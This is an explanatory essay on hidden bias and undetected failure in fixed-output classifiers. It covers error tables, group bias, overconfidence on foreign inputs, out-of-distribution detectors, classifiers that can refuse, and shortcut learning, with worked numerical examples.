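# Hidden bias and undetected failure in classifiers with fixed outputs and uncontrolled inputs

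## What a classifier is and what a fixed list of answers guarantees

A classifier is a system that assigns each input one answer from a fixed list. A spam filter sorts every email into "spam" or "not spam". A face-matching program reports "match" or "no match". The answer may concern the future, such as whether a loan applicant will repay, or an unknown fact about the past, such as whether a set of transactions involved fraud.

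A classifier with a fixed list of answers cannot give an answer outside that list, and a tester can count its mistakes. Both properties are useful, and they make the classifier look safe. But it can still apply the wrong rule, make more mistakes about one group of people than about another, or label an input that its makers never planned for, and the usual test can miss all of these problems.

### From labelled examples to an answer

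Building a classifier starts with labelled examples, which are past inputs paired with the answers that somebody recorded as right. For a spam filter, these are old emails that people have marked. In training, a learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, represents each example as a pair (x, y), where x is the observable features and y is the label. The algorithm looks for a score r(x) that comes close to the labels, for instance by minimizing the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all the examples.

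The ideal score for an input is the true share of positives among all inputs with the same features. No collection of examples is large enough to measure that share directly, because the number of possible feature combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. The algorithm has to approximate it, for most inputs by extending a pattern from examples that are similar but not identical.

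To turn a score into an answer, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system gives the positive answer. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from its course for developers, gives the example of two emails that a model scores at 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5 both go to the spam folder, and with a threshold of 0.95 only the first does. If the score is a true probability, a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors, which is the right goal when the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If losing a real email is worse than seeing some spam, the threshold should be higher. How much worse it is cannot be determined from the data, so any choice of threshold implies a judgement about how bad each mistake is, even if nobody made that judgement deliberately.

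### The held-out test

Developers check the result with a standard method called a held-out test, which scores the model on examples set aside from the same collection used for training. This prevents a model from getting a perfect score just by storing its training examples. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a guide for students, describes a collection of 1,000 items with 900 for training and 100 for testing, and advises using the test items only once if possible. A developer who looks at the result, changes a setting and tests again is gradually fitting the model to those 100 items.

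A small invented case shows what such a test produces. Suppose a spam filter faces 1,000 held-out emails, of which 100 are spam.

| | Actually spam | Actually legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter answers "spam" | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) |
| Filter answers "not spam" | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives (legitimate emails) that the filter labels positive, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives (spam) that the filter labels negative, here 20 of 100, or 20%.

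The accuracy figure is less impressive than it sounds, since a filter that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Suppose the developers raise the threshold, and the filter now catches 60 spam emails and misfiles only 9 legitimate ones. Accuracy rises to 95.1%, but twice as much spam gets through. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user minds missed spam or misfiled legitimate email more.

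Even a full table describes only the data it was computed from. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but that the ranking of models does, at least for the image classifiers of the 2010s. So a held-out test is decent evidence that one filter beats another, but much weaker evidence that either will be right 93.5% of the time on next year's mail.

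### What the fixed list does guarantee

A constrained output can only take values from a list set in advance. Its first benefit is that the possible mistakes also form a finite list. Two answers allow two kinds of error, and k answers allow k(k − 1), so ten categories give ninety, which a designer can work through. *Safety*, a chapter from a textbook on software that contains machine learning, recommends doing this for every model by asking in what ways a prediction may be wrong and then what hazards may follow. A designer can't answer the first question completely for a program that writes free text.

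The list also excludes any unforeseen kind of output, so a spam filter cannot produce a drug dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, considers this property important. Its *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes models that classify or predict risk as "generally considered reproducible", and warns that the breadth of generative models, which produce new text or images, can make the limits of a device's output uncertain. By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, apparently none of them generative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

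The FDA's reasoning also depends on bounded inputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes an FDA discussion paper saying that the agency has traditionally evaluated "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" by testing it extensively on a representative sample of both. A fixed list of answers limits the outputs but not the inputs, and nobody can draw a representative sample of inputs without knowing what will arrive.

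Developers can also restrict a language model to a fixed list of answers. The model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In constrained decoding, a program blocks every token that would break the required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, for the same prompt and preceding reasoning, this generally improves the final answer because probability moves from invalid answers to valid ones.

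The direct harm of a single answer is also bounded, but by factors outside the classifier. *Safety* states that software by itself cannot be unsafe, and that harm arises only when a machine or a person acts on what the software produces. The answer "spam" moves a message to a folder from which its owner can retrieve it, while the answer "match" may send police officers to someone's door. Both systems have two possible answers, and shortening the list would not make the second system less harmful. The harm depends on whether a person reviews the answer before it is acted on and whether anyone can undo the action.

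### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

The drawback of a fixed list is that every wrong answer is well formed. A legitimate email in the spam folder carries the same label as the junk around it. Garbled output would at least show the reader that something had gone wrong, but a classifier never produces any.

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ran five small language models on 14 tasks, such as extracting the fields of a receipt, with and without a forced format, and measured form and content separately. The constraint raised the share of outputs that fitted the format to 100% for every model, from between 78.6% and 100% without it. It also corrected some errors of content, such as prices written as text instead of numbers, but other errors remained. On a task that called for a web search and an email, the smallest model produced only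 the search and scored 0.2 out of 1 both with and without the constraint. Its output passed the format check because the format required only one action. A second model produced both actions and earned full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

We can't estimate how common such errors are from fourteen hand-made tasks, and filling in a record is less constrained than picking one label. The problem is worse for a true classifier, whose output always passes a format check, so passing is no evidence that the label is correct.

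An undetected failure is a wrong result that no test, alarm or monitoring measure in use distinguishes from a right one. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) defines this formally as a case where a system is failing but every deployed measure returns a value it could equally well return if the system were working properly. Bajaj separates failures that an available but uninstalled measure would catch from failures that no function of the available signals could reveal. Most of a spam filter's false positives are of the first kind, since the operator could count how often users rescue messages from the spam folder. A lender's wrongful refusals are harder to detect because the refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so the lender's own records don't show the mistake.

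Mistakes in building a classifier can also go unnoticed. *Are We Lost in the Woods?* (2026) reports that specialists often struggle to find "silent semantic faults", such as forgetting to deal with overlapping features before training a model that is sensitive to them. When the results are poor, developers still have to work out whether the cause is a bug or a poor choice of model.

### Two places where control can be missing

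An uncontrolled input is training data or live input that nobody has selected for the task or checked for suitability. Problems can therefore arise during training or later, when the classifier is in use.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. If most of the bears in a collection stand in snow, a classifier can fit the labels nearly as well by detecting snow as by detecting bears. Held-out photographs from the same collection contain the same snow, so a classifier that learned the wrong rule can still score well on the test. Training collections can also have gaps, or labels that the human annotators got wrong. The FDA observes that the developers of large generative models typically cannot know everything their datasets contain.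 Classifiers built on those models inherit this problem.

A classifier that learned stop signs from clear pictures will have trouble with one in a snowstorm, however carefully its makers checked the pictures. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The National Academies also give a medical example, in which a veterans' hospital installs an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients, and conditions that were rare in training become common. Some inputs in use fit none of the categories on the list, but the classifier still assigns them one of its labels.

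The makers of a factory camera that photographs one product under one lamp control both its training pictures and its live inputs. The makers of a phone app that accepts any picture have little control over its live inputs, and if they gathered their training pictures from the web without checking them, they didn't control those either.

### What counts as bias

Bias here means one of two things: errors that fall systematically on one group, or labels that are themselves systematically wrong.

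The spam table can hide bias. Suppose that 800 of the 900 legitimate emails are in English and 100 are in another language, and that 20 of the 45 false positives are in English and 25 are in the other language. The false positive rate is then 2.5% for English mail and 25% for the rest. The overall figures would be the same if the errors were spread evenly, so nobody will see the difference without splitting the table by language.

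Such a gap can arise even if nobody intends it and the data never mentions the group. *Classification* uses the body mass index, weight divided by height squared, with a threshold of 30 as a crude classifier for diabetes risk. The index overstates risk for tall people because weight grows faster than height squared. If a person were 10% larger in every direction, weight would rise by about 33%, height squared by 21%, and the index by 10%. Someone at 28 would move to nearly 31, past the threshold, with the same build. Deleting group membership from the data is a poor remedy, since many features that each correlate slightly with a group can together identify it quite accurately.

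*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) lists three other prominent definitions of fairness, each requiring something to be equal across groups: the share of positive answers, the error rates, or the chance that a given answer is correct. The spam example does not meet the error-rate definition. A classifier can meet one definition and fail another, so readers learn little from a claim that a classifier is "fair" unless it specifies the definition.

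Wrong labels are harder to find. Courts that want to know who will commit another crime have records only of who was caught. According to lecture slides from Princeton, using these records as a substitute assumes that they capture actual reoffending equally well for both groups. If the police record one group's offences more fully, the labels overstate that group's risk. The held-out examples carry the same error, so the table can show even results across groups when the decisions are uneven. Splitting the table further will not reveal this problem, because only evidence from outside the records can expose it.

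### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical argument can show what must happen under stated assumptions, for example to an input far from all the training data, but not how often it happens. Controlled experiments are closer to practice. A researcher who plants a false cue in the training data knows in advance which wrong rule the model might learn, and can check whether the model learned it and whether a held-out test showed any sign of it. However, planted cues may be cruder than naturally occurring ones.

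Audits with matched inputs change one detail, such as the group a sentence names, and keep everything else the same, so any change in the answer comes from that detail. These audits do not measure how often such sentences occur in real use. When researchers test published models on data from new places, they learn whether the reported success holds there, but if it does not, they often cannot tell why.

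Independent tests of systems in use can report error rates by group and by threshold. Of these sources, only the records of decision systems deployed in hospitals, welfare offices and courts document what happened to people. These records are also the messiest, because they mix the classifier's errors with the decisions of the officials who used it.

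## Inputs that fit none of the categories

The simplest uncontrolled input is one that belongs to none of the categories. A cat-and-dog classifier given a photograph of a toaster will return "cat" or "dog", sometimes with high confidence. How the classifier calculates its answer explains why this happens and why the obvious fixes only partly work.

### Why every input gets a label

Most neural-network classifiers first compute a raw score for each category. A function called softmax then converts the scores into numbers that behave like probabilities. With k categories and raw scores z₁ to zₖ, the output for category i is

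pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the outputs always add up to one. The classifier returns the category with the largest output, and that output is its confidence. The formula has no term for "something else", so all the probability goes to the known categories, whatever the picture shows.

Suppose a picture gets a raw score of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(1) is about 2.7, "cat" gets 54.6 / 57.3, or about 95%, and "dog" gets the other 5%. The classifier reports "cat" at 95% even if the picture shows a toaster. The figure only makes sense as the probability that the picture shows a cat, given that it shows either a cat or a dog.

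Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores, which could help identify inputs that fit no category. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the outputs unchanged, so scores of 14 and 11 give the higher-scoring category 95%, and so do scores of −6 and −9. A clear photograph of a cat might produce the first pair and a photograph of a toaster the second, but the classifier would report the same confidence for both.

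In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the premise behind this design the closed-set assumption, which is that the only categories that exist are those in the data. A held-out test relies on the same assumption. If the test set contains only cats and dogs, the accuracy figure doesn't measure how the classifier handles a toaster. The same applies to a language model restricted to fixed labels.

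### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that for a common class of networks, confidence eventually rises as inputs become stranger, rather than falling, which would be more helpful.

A ReLU network is built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing factor moves the input outward in a straight line until it enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each category's score changes at a constant rate. If one category's score rises faster than the others, its lead grows without limit, and softmax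 turns that lead into a confidence approaching 100%.

For example, suppose that in the last region the "cat" score rises by 0.5 for each unit of α and the "dog" score by 0.2, with no other difference between them. At α = 10 the gap is 3 and the confidence is 95%, as in the toaster example. The confidence rises to 99.8% at α = 20 and 99.99% at α = 30, even if these inputs are far from any example of a cat.

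The theorem applies only to piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks, so it doesn't cover vision transformers, a newer type of image network. It requires that no two categories have exactly the same rates of change within a region, and it covers almost every starting input. Inputs must also be free to grow without limit. Photographs violate this condition because a pixel has a maximum brightness, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that bounded inputs rule out arbitrarily high confidence. The theorem is therefore more worrying for a classifier that reads sums of money or unscaled sensor values than for one that reads pictures.

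For bounded inputs such as images, Hein and colleagues proposed a training method that penalises high confidence at points far from the training data, and at the point near each of these where confidence is highest. They report that this lowered confidence on distant inputs and left the error rate on the original task about the same. We cannot predict from the theorem how a given network will respond to a picture of a toaster, so that has to be tested by experiment.

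### Open-set recognition

In 2013 Scheirer and colleagues formally defined open-set recognition, the task of labelling the known categories correctly while also recognising inputs that belong to none of them. A classifier that separates cats from dogs with a straight boundary labels everything on one side "cat", including vast areas that contain no training examples. Scheirer and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for labelling such areas, which they called open space risk, and minimising it together with the ordinary errors. The penalty favours a boundary that encloses the cat examples over one that only separates them from the dogs.

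It is hard to decide how tightly to draw the boundary around the known examples. The system rejects unusual cats if the boundary is too tight and accepts toasters if it is too loose. Examples of other things would help to place the boundary, but as Valdenegro-Toro points out, the set of unknown categories is unbounded, so no collection can represent all of it.

### A confidence cut-off, and when refusing is cheaper

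The easiest remedy, which requires no retraining, is to withhold any answer whose confidence is below a cut-off. But the toaster's 95% still passes a cut-off of 90%. Developers can soften the outputs by dividing all the raw scores by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 2 lowers the toaster's confidence to about 82%. However, a real cat with scores of 4 and 1 also drops to about 82%, so any cut-off that accepts the cat also accepts the toaster.

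A cut-off is better suited to a different problem, which is ambiguity between known categories. C. K. Chow, in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals. Suppose that a wrong label costs $100, that sending the picture to a person costs $10, and that a right label costs nothing. If the leading category has probability p, guessing costs 100 × (1 − p) dollars on average. Refusing is cheaper when that exceeds $10, which means whenever p is below 90%. In general, when right answers are free, a system should refuse if

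1 − p > (cost of refusing) / (cost of an error)

At 95% confidence, a guess costs $5 on average, so the classifier should answer. At 80%, a guess costs $20, so it should refuse. If the human check cost $60, a two-category classifier should never refuse, because its leading category always has a probability of at least 50% and a guess therefore never costs more than $50 on average.

Chow's rule gives the lowest average cost if p is the true probability of being right. For the toaster, that probability is zero and the guess costs $100, but a system that uses the softmax output as p will calculate an expected cost of $5. The rule works for a blurred photograph that could be either animal, provided that the classifier's confidence matches how often it is right.

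That match also weakens under milder changes. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment that corrupts test images at five levels of severity. As the corruption increased, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened for several methods of estimating uncertainty. It widened least for ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained networks.

### What detectors measure

Researchers have also built out-of-distribution detectors, which score each input by how unusual it is and reject it if the score passes a threshold. Many derive that score from the classifier itself. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this approach is mistaken and that better scoring formulas will not fix it.

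Some of these detectors use the classifier's confidence or raw scores to measure whether one known label scores clearly above the others. Others use its features, the internal numbers from which the last layer computes the raw scores, and measure how far these lie from the features of the training examples. Neither method estimates the quantity of interest, which is the probability that the input came from a different source than the training examples. As a result, these detectors can flag an ordinary picture that is ambiguous and miss a foreign one that looks like a clear case of a known category.

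Training a network to tell cars from trucks rewards features that differ between cars and trucks, but does not reward features that differ between trucks and dogs. If the network's features don't distinguish trucks from dogs, no formula applied to those features can recover the distinction.

In small-scale experiments, Li and colleagues trained one network on cars and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs "truck" with high confidence, and its confidence scores for dogs overlapped entirely with its scores for real trucks. A second network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost coincided with its features for cats. A detector based on distance between features scored 0.537 at picking out the dogs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

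They then tested networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The foreign inputs were images of objects outside those categories, of textures, and of plant and animal species. They set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary images and counted how many foreign ones it also accepted. Detectors that used a cut-off on softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of the foreign images on average across 14 networks. Detectors that used the raw scores, which retain information that softmax discards, still accepted more than 60%.

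Confidence-based detectors also made the opposite mistake of treating ordinary images as foreign. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is right and the network's confidence is lower. The detectors could barely separate these photographs from ones that fit none of the categories, scoring only about 0.6 on the same scale.

To find out how much of the error a better formula could remove, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle, a simple linear classifier that sees labelled examples of both ordinary and foreign features. A real detector has no labelled foreign examples, because nobody knows in advance what will arrive. On the harder foreign collections, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups, and they call the remaining error irreducible.

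Part of the error was avoidable in principle, because feature-based detectors did more than 10 percentage points better on average when they used only the most informative combinations of features. But choosing those combinations required examples of the foreign images, and the best choice for one foreign collection made detection worse on others.

The detectors also had high miss rates in a test on text. The test used a language model that was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and was 96% accurate on its own test data. When the detectors were set to accept 95% of ordinary sentence pairs, they also accepted at least 95% of pairs from a collection based on image captions. This is weaker evidence because those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so the model may have labelled many of them correctly, and accepting them may have done no harm.

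### Attempts to repair the detectors

One popular fix, called outlier exposure, adds images that belong to none of the categories during training and trains the network to spread its confidence evenly across all the categories for those images. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection for most collections of such images, though not for handwritten digits. However, it also made the network less confident about unfamiliar-looking images of known categories, and accuracy fell by more than 10% on those that were corrupted or came from a different source.

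A "none of the above" category addresses the forced choice more directly, because softmax can assign the remaining probability to it. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra category, because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra category works when developers can collect examples that resemble the inputs the classifier will receive. Developers of a factory camera may be able to list the usual stray objects, but developers of a phone app that accepts any picture can't.

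Ensembles offer another signal, because separately trained networks may give different outputs for a foreign input. But more training data makes the networks' outputs more similar, even for foreign inputs. In an experiment with a statistical approximation to an ensemble, detection got worse as the amount of ordinary training data grew.

Other researchers model the ordinary data directly and reject whatever is improbable under the model. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why this can fail. Suppose ordinary and foreign inputs are equally common, with ordinary inputs spread around 0 in a bell curve and foreign inputs spread around 2 with the same width. A perfect model of the ordinary data assigns −2 and 2 the same low probability. But an input at 2 is about seven times as likely to be foreign as ordinary, while an input at −2 is about 400 times as likely to be ordinary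 as foreign. The detector cannot distinguish these cases without some information about foreign inputs.

Larger networks help the confidence cut-off catch more foreign images. When these images showed objects outside the 1,000 categories, the cut-off missed 83% of them with one of the smallest networks and 56% with the largest, which still had an irreducible error of more than 5%. Some of the best results came from networks whose earlier training had included pictures similar to the foreign ones, so part of the gain may come from the test images being less foreign to those networks.

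The limit may not be "irreducible", because the oracle could only draw a flat boundary between the two groups, and a curved one might separate them better. The limit is also specific to one classifier's features. A separate detector with its own features could pick up distinctions that the classifier ignores, although its designers would still have to decide which distinctions matter.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes networks that assign belief to sets of categories, such as "cat or dog", as well as to single categories, and reports that they detect inputs outside the categories better than traditional approaches do. This may well improve benchmark results, but Li and colleagues' main objection seems to apply here too, because a network whose training never required it to distinguish dogs from trucks can put all its belief in "truck" when shown a dog.

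### Classifiers that may refuse

Engineers who build safety-critical systems assume that the classifier will sometimes be wrong and try to turn as many wrong answers as possible into refusals, which the rest of the system can handle. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes nine designs of this kind. An input check screens for unusual data before the classifier's answer goes any further. An output check rejects answers below a confidence cut-off, and a safety wrapper combines the two checks. Other designs use several classifiers, either taking a vote or trying them in turn until one gives an answer with high enough confidence.

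Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a classifier that can refuse to answer, because each input can produce a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. In one experiment, a standard classifier, a random forest, sorted computer network traffic into normal activity and attacks. Alone, it classified 87.7% of inputs correctly and 12.3% incorrectly. With a safety wrapper, it classified 75.2% correctly and 2.5% incorrectly, and refused to answer for the other 22.3%. The wrapper removed about four-fifths of the errors, but 56% of its refusals replaced answers that would have been right.

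Khokhar and colleagues simulated unknown inputs by leaving some types of attack or fault out of the training data and including them only in the test data. The table shows their results for the random forest on three datasets, with an input check and with a fixed confidence cut-off of 80%.

| | Network attacks | Metro system faults | Software errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, no refusals allowed | 12.3% | 12.6% | 6.2% |
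| Wrong answers with the input check | 2.6% | under 0.1% | 1.8% |
| All inputs that the input check refused | 22.2% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Withheld types that the input check refused | 83% | 100% | 82% |
| Withheld types that the confidence cut-off refused | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The metro data contain a clear undetected failure. The withheld fault was an oil leak, which made up about 12% of the test data, close to the classifier's total error rate. Refusing all the oil leaks removed nearly all the errors, so the classifier must have been labelling almost every leak "normal". The cut-off caught none of these errors because the classifier was at least 80% confident in each.

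A better choice of cut-off sometimes helps. In an earlier paper, also called *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues compared the fixed 80% cut-off with one set separately for each classifier to refuse about 15% of a validation sample. On the network traffic, the fixed cut-off left the random forest's errors at 12.3%. The adjusted one reduced them to 3.9% while refusing 9.7% of inputs, and 87% of those refusals prevented an error. On the metro data, however, the adjusted cut-off only reduced errors from 12.6% to 11.4%. The fixed cut-off was also far too strict for logistic regression, a simpler classifier, refusing 62% of the network traffic.

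These results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the two groups tested different things. Here, every unknown input still had a correct label on the list. An oil leak of a kind absent from training is still a "fault", and a flower in a rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered picture is still a flower. The input check is also a classifier, which separates known from unknown data, so it needs examples of unknown data. The porcupine experiment suggests that it will work best on inputs that resemble those examples.

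The image results are also harder to interpret. Khokhar and colleagues report that one input check refused between 83% and 99% of images when all of them were altered, but only about 3% on average in mixed tests where a fifth were altered. If it had refused 83% of the altered images in the mixed tests, it would have refused at least 16% of all images. The figures for the three datasets in the table don't have this discrepancy.

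Whether refusals are useful depends on what happens next. A car that can't read a road sign can check its GPS data or alert the driver. A train can stop when a component gives no output, and railway systems already treat repeated missing outputs as a malfunction. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its designers need another way for it to continue without the answer. If a person has to review the refused inputs, the number of refusals also matters. At the rates measured on the network traffic, a system handling a million events a day would send about 223,000 for review, including roughly 125,000 that the classifier had labelled correctly.

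## Why a good test score can hide a wrong rule

A classifier can also fail on inputs that do belong to one of its categories. Training may produce a rule that labels nearly every example in the collection correctly but is not the rule the developers wanted. Testing on examples from the same collection often cannot distinguish the two rules, so a good score can hide a large difference between them.

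### What a held-out test guarantees

A good score on a held-out test is a limited guarantee. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it as covering a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Two sets of data share a distribution if the same process generates the cases and the same method selects them. Developers meet this condition for the test set by randomly splitting one collection into training and test data, but the split does not ensure that live cases come from the same distribution.

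The test score is a sound estimate of live accuracy only if the live cases come from the same source as the test cases and the test labels are correct. Even then, it estimates only average accuracy, and its precision depends on the number of test cases.

A factory camera that photographs one product under one lamp can meet both conditions if inspectors check the labels and nobody changes the product. Testers can also meet the first condition by drawing test cases at random from the live ones and labelling them afterwards. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes this for audits of AI systems. The auditor commits to a secret random selection before the first case arrives, so a system that can recognise test cases cannot treat them differently. The test is valid only for the period it covers, because spammers change their wording and factories change their products.

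Most tests do not have this design. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that assuming training and test data come from the same source is rarely justified in real-world settings, and they cite a description of this assumption as "the big lie in machine learning".

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose a developer wants a classifier to tell cows from camels and collects equal numbers of photographs of each. In 95% of the photographs, the background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand. One possible rule uses the animal's appearance and is right 95% of the time, whatever the background. Another uses only the background, with "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, and is also right 95% of the time because that is how often the background matches.

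| Pictures whose background matches the animal | Animal rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (the held-out test) | 95% right | 95% right |
| 75% | 95% right | 75% right |
| 50% (background unrelated to the animal) | 95% right | 50% right |

In the last row the background rule does no better than a coin toss.

An inequality from deVadoss explains the size of the drop. When the mix of cases changes, the average error rate can change by at most the share of cases that moves from one type to another, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest error rates of any type. The background rule is never wrong when the background matches and always wrong when it doesn't, so its gap is 100 points, which a single test score does not reveal. Between the first row and the last, 45 of every 100 pictures move from matching to not matching, so the error can rise by up to 45 points, and here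 it rises by the full 45. The animal rule has the same error rate on both types, so changing the mix does not raise its error.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. The score then gives no reason to prefer the animal rule. Their experiments found that the rule a model learns can depend on details as incidental as the random numbers used to start training.

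They distinguish this tie from a direct conflict between the test and the purpose. If the background matched in 97% of the pictures, the background rule would score two points higher on the test, and a developer who always kept the best-scoring model would choose it. The developer would have to accept lower test accuracy to get the right rule. In a tie, an extra requirement, such as equal accuracy on grass and sand, could select the animal rule without lowering the score.

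A developer who had both models could notice the problem by comparing their answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two models disagree on 9.5% of the test pictures, and the developer could examine those. But *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) says that the usual practice of training one model and reporting its score hides the alternatives. The paper proposes training several models at once with a penalty that forces them to use different features. If several of these models fit the data, the task is underspecified.

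That method reveals the ambiguity but does not resolve it. Teney and colleagues point out that a bird classifier should rely on shape and ignore the background, while colour can be the better guide for traffic signs. The pictures and labels don't contain this information, so someone who knows the task has to supply it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of finding the smallest test that can decide between two candidate models. This helps a tester who already has a particular rival rule in mind.

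Accidental ties limit testing, and there are also proofs that input-output testing cannot find some deliberate alterations to a classifier.

### Why training favours the easier feature

When two rules fit the data equally well, training tends to produce the one that is easier to learn.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned the position rule.

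Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not what the classifier is meant to detect. The definition depends on what people intended, because position predicted the label in the training pictures as well as shape did. The field still has no agreed formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), although existing accounts all treat shortcuts as easy to learn. A shortcut also appears in the held-out pictures, as the snow behind the bears did, so the test does not reveal it.

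A network's design partly determines which rules are easy for it to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, could not have used the position shortcut. For most designs, nobody can list in advance which shortcuts a design rules out.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how strong the preference for easy features can be. They defined a feature as simple if the best boundary between the labels needs only a few straight pieces. Their artificial data had one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex ones that each allowed 100%. Along each complex feature, the two labels alternated in seven bands, so a single cut could not separate them.

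Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with the simple feature as well scored about 95% on held-out data. When the researchers scrambled the simple feature, the accuracy of these networks fell to about 50%, which means that they had ignored all the complex features. The preference for simplicity therefore lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by about five points, rather than only deciding between equally accurate rules. A developer who saw only the 95% score would have had no sign that a perfect rule was available.

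The same researchers stacked two small pictures into one, with a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Several standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and swapping in the wrong vehicle didn't change their answers. Yet a network trained on the vehicles alone was 95.4% accurate. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to make networks use the vehicle in these stacked pictures, so they can learn to do so even if ordinary training doesn't teach them to.

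An inequality in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows how strength and reliability trade off in a very simple model. One feature, the core, always agrees with the label. The other, the shortcut, agrees with it in a share α of the examples. Each has a strength, which is the size of the number that the model receives. The shortcut dominates if

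strength of shortcut × (2α − 1) > strength of core

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label minus the share in which it disagrees. When training starts from zero, the first step changes the weight on each feature in proportion to the average product of the feature and the label. The two sides of the inequality are these averages for the shortcut and the core. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples, it needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core to get the larger weight at this step. If it agrees in 75%, it has to be twice as strong, and at 50% it can't get the larger weight however strong it is.

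Image classifiers can favour a feature because it is large. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In one experiment, the colours of a square and a circle both predicted the label, and the network relied too much on whichever shape covered more of the picture, even when that shape was the less reliable guide. This may be one reason why networks so often use the background to classify photographs of animals, since the background usually covers more of the picture than the animal does.

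Hermann and colleagues measured this excess reliance relative to the best possible classifier for the same data. Deeper networks showed more excess reliance, and linear models showed little. The inequality above was derived for a linear model, so it may describe training better than it describes the finished classifier.

Developers often hope that more data will solve the problem. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when it will. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, with a total length of

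length of the rule + N × (extra bits needed per label when using that rule)

where N is the number of training examples. A simple rule is short but may leave more to be explained about each label. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the background rule and 5,000 to describe the animal rule, and that the animal rule saves 0.2 bits per label. The animal rule gives the shorter total once N exceeds 4,000 / 0.2, or 20,000 examples. With fewer examples, the background rule is shorter.

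In the cow and camel collection, however, the two rules predict the labels equally well. The saving per label is therefore zero, and adding more pictures from the same source never makes up for the animal rule's greater length. Pictures in which the background doesn't match the animal would help, because the animal rule predicts their labels better.

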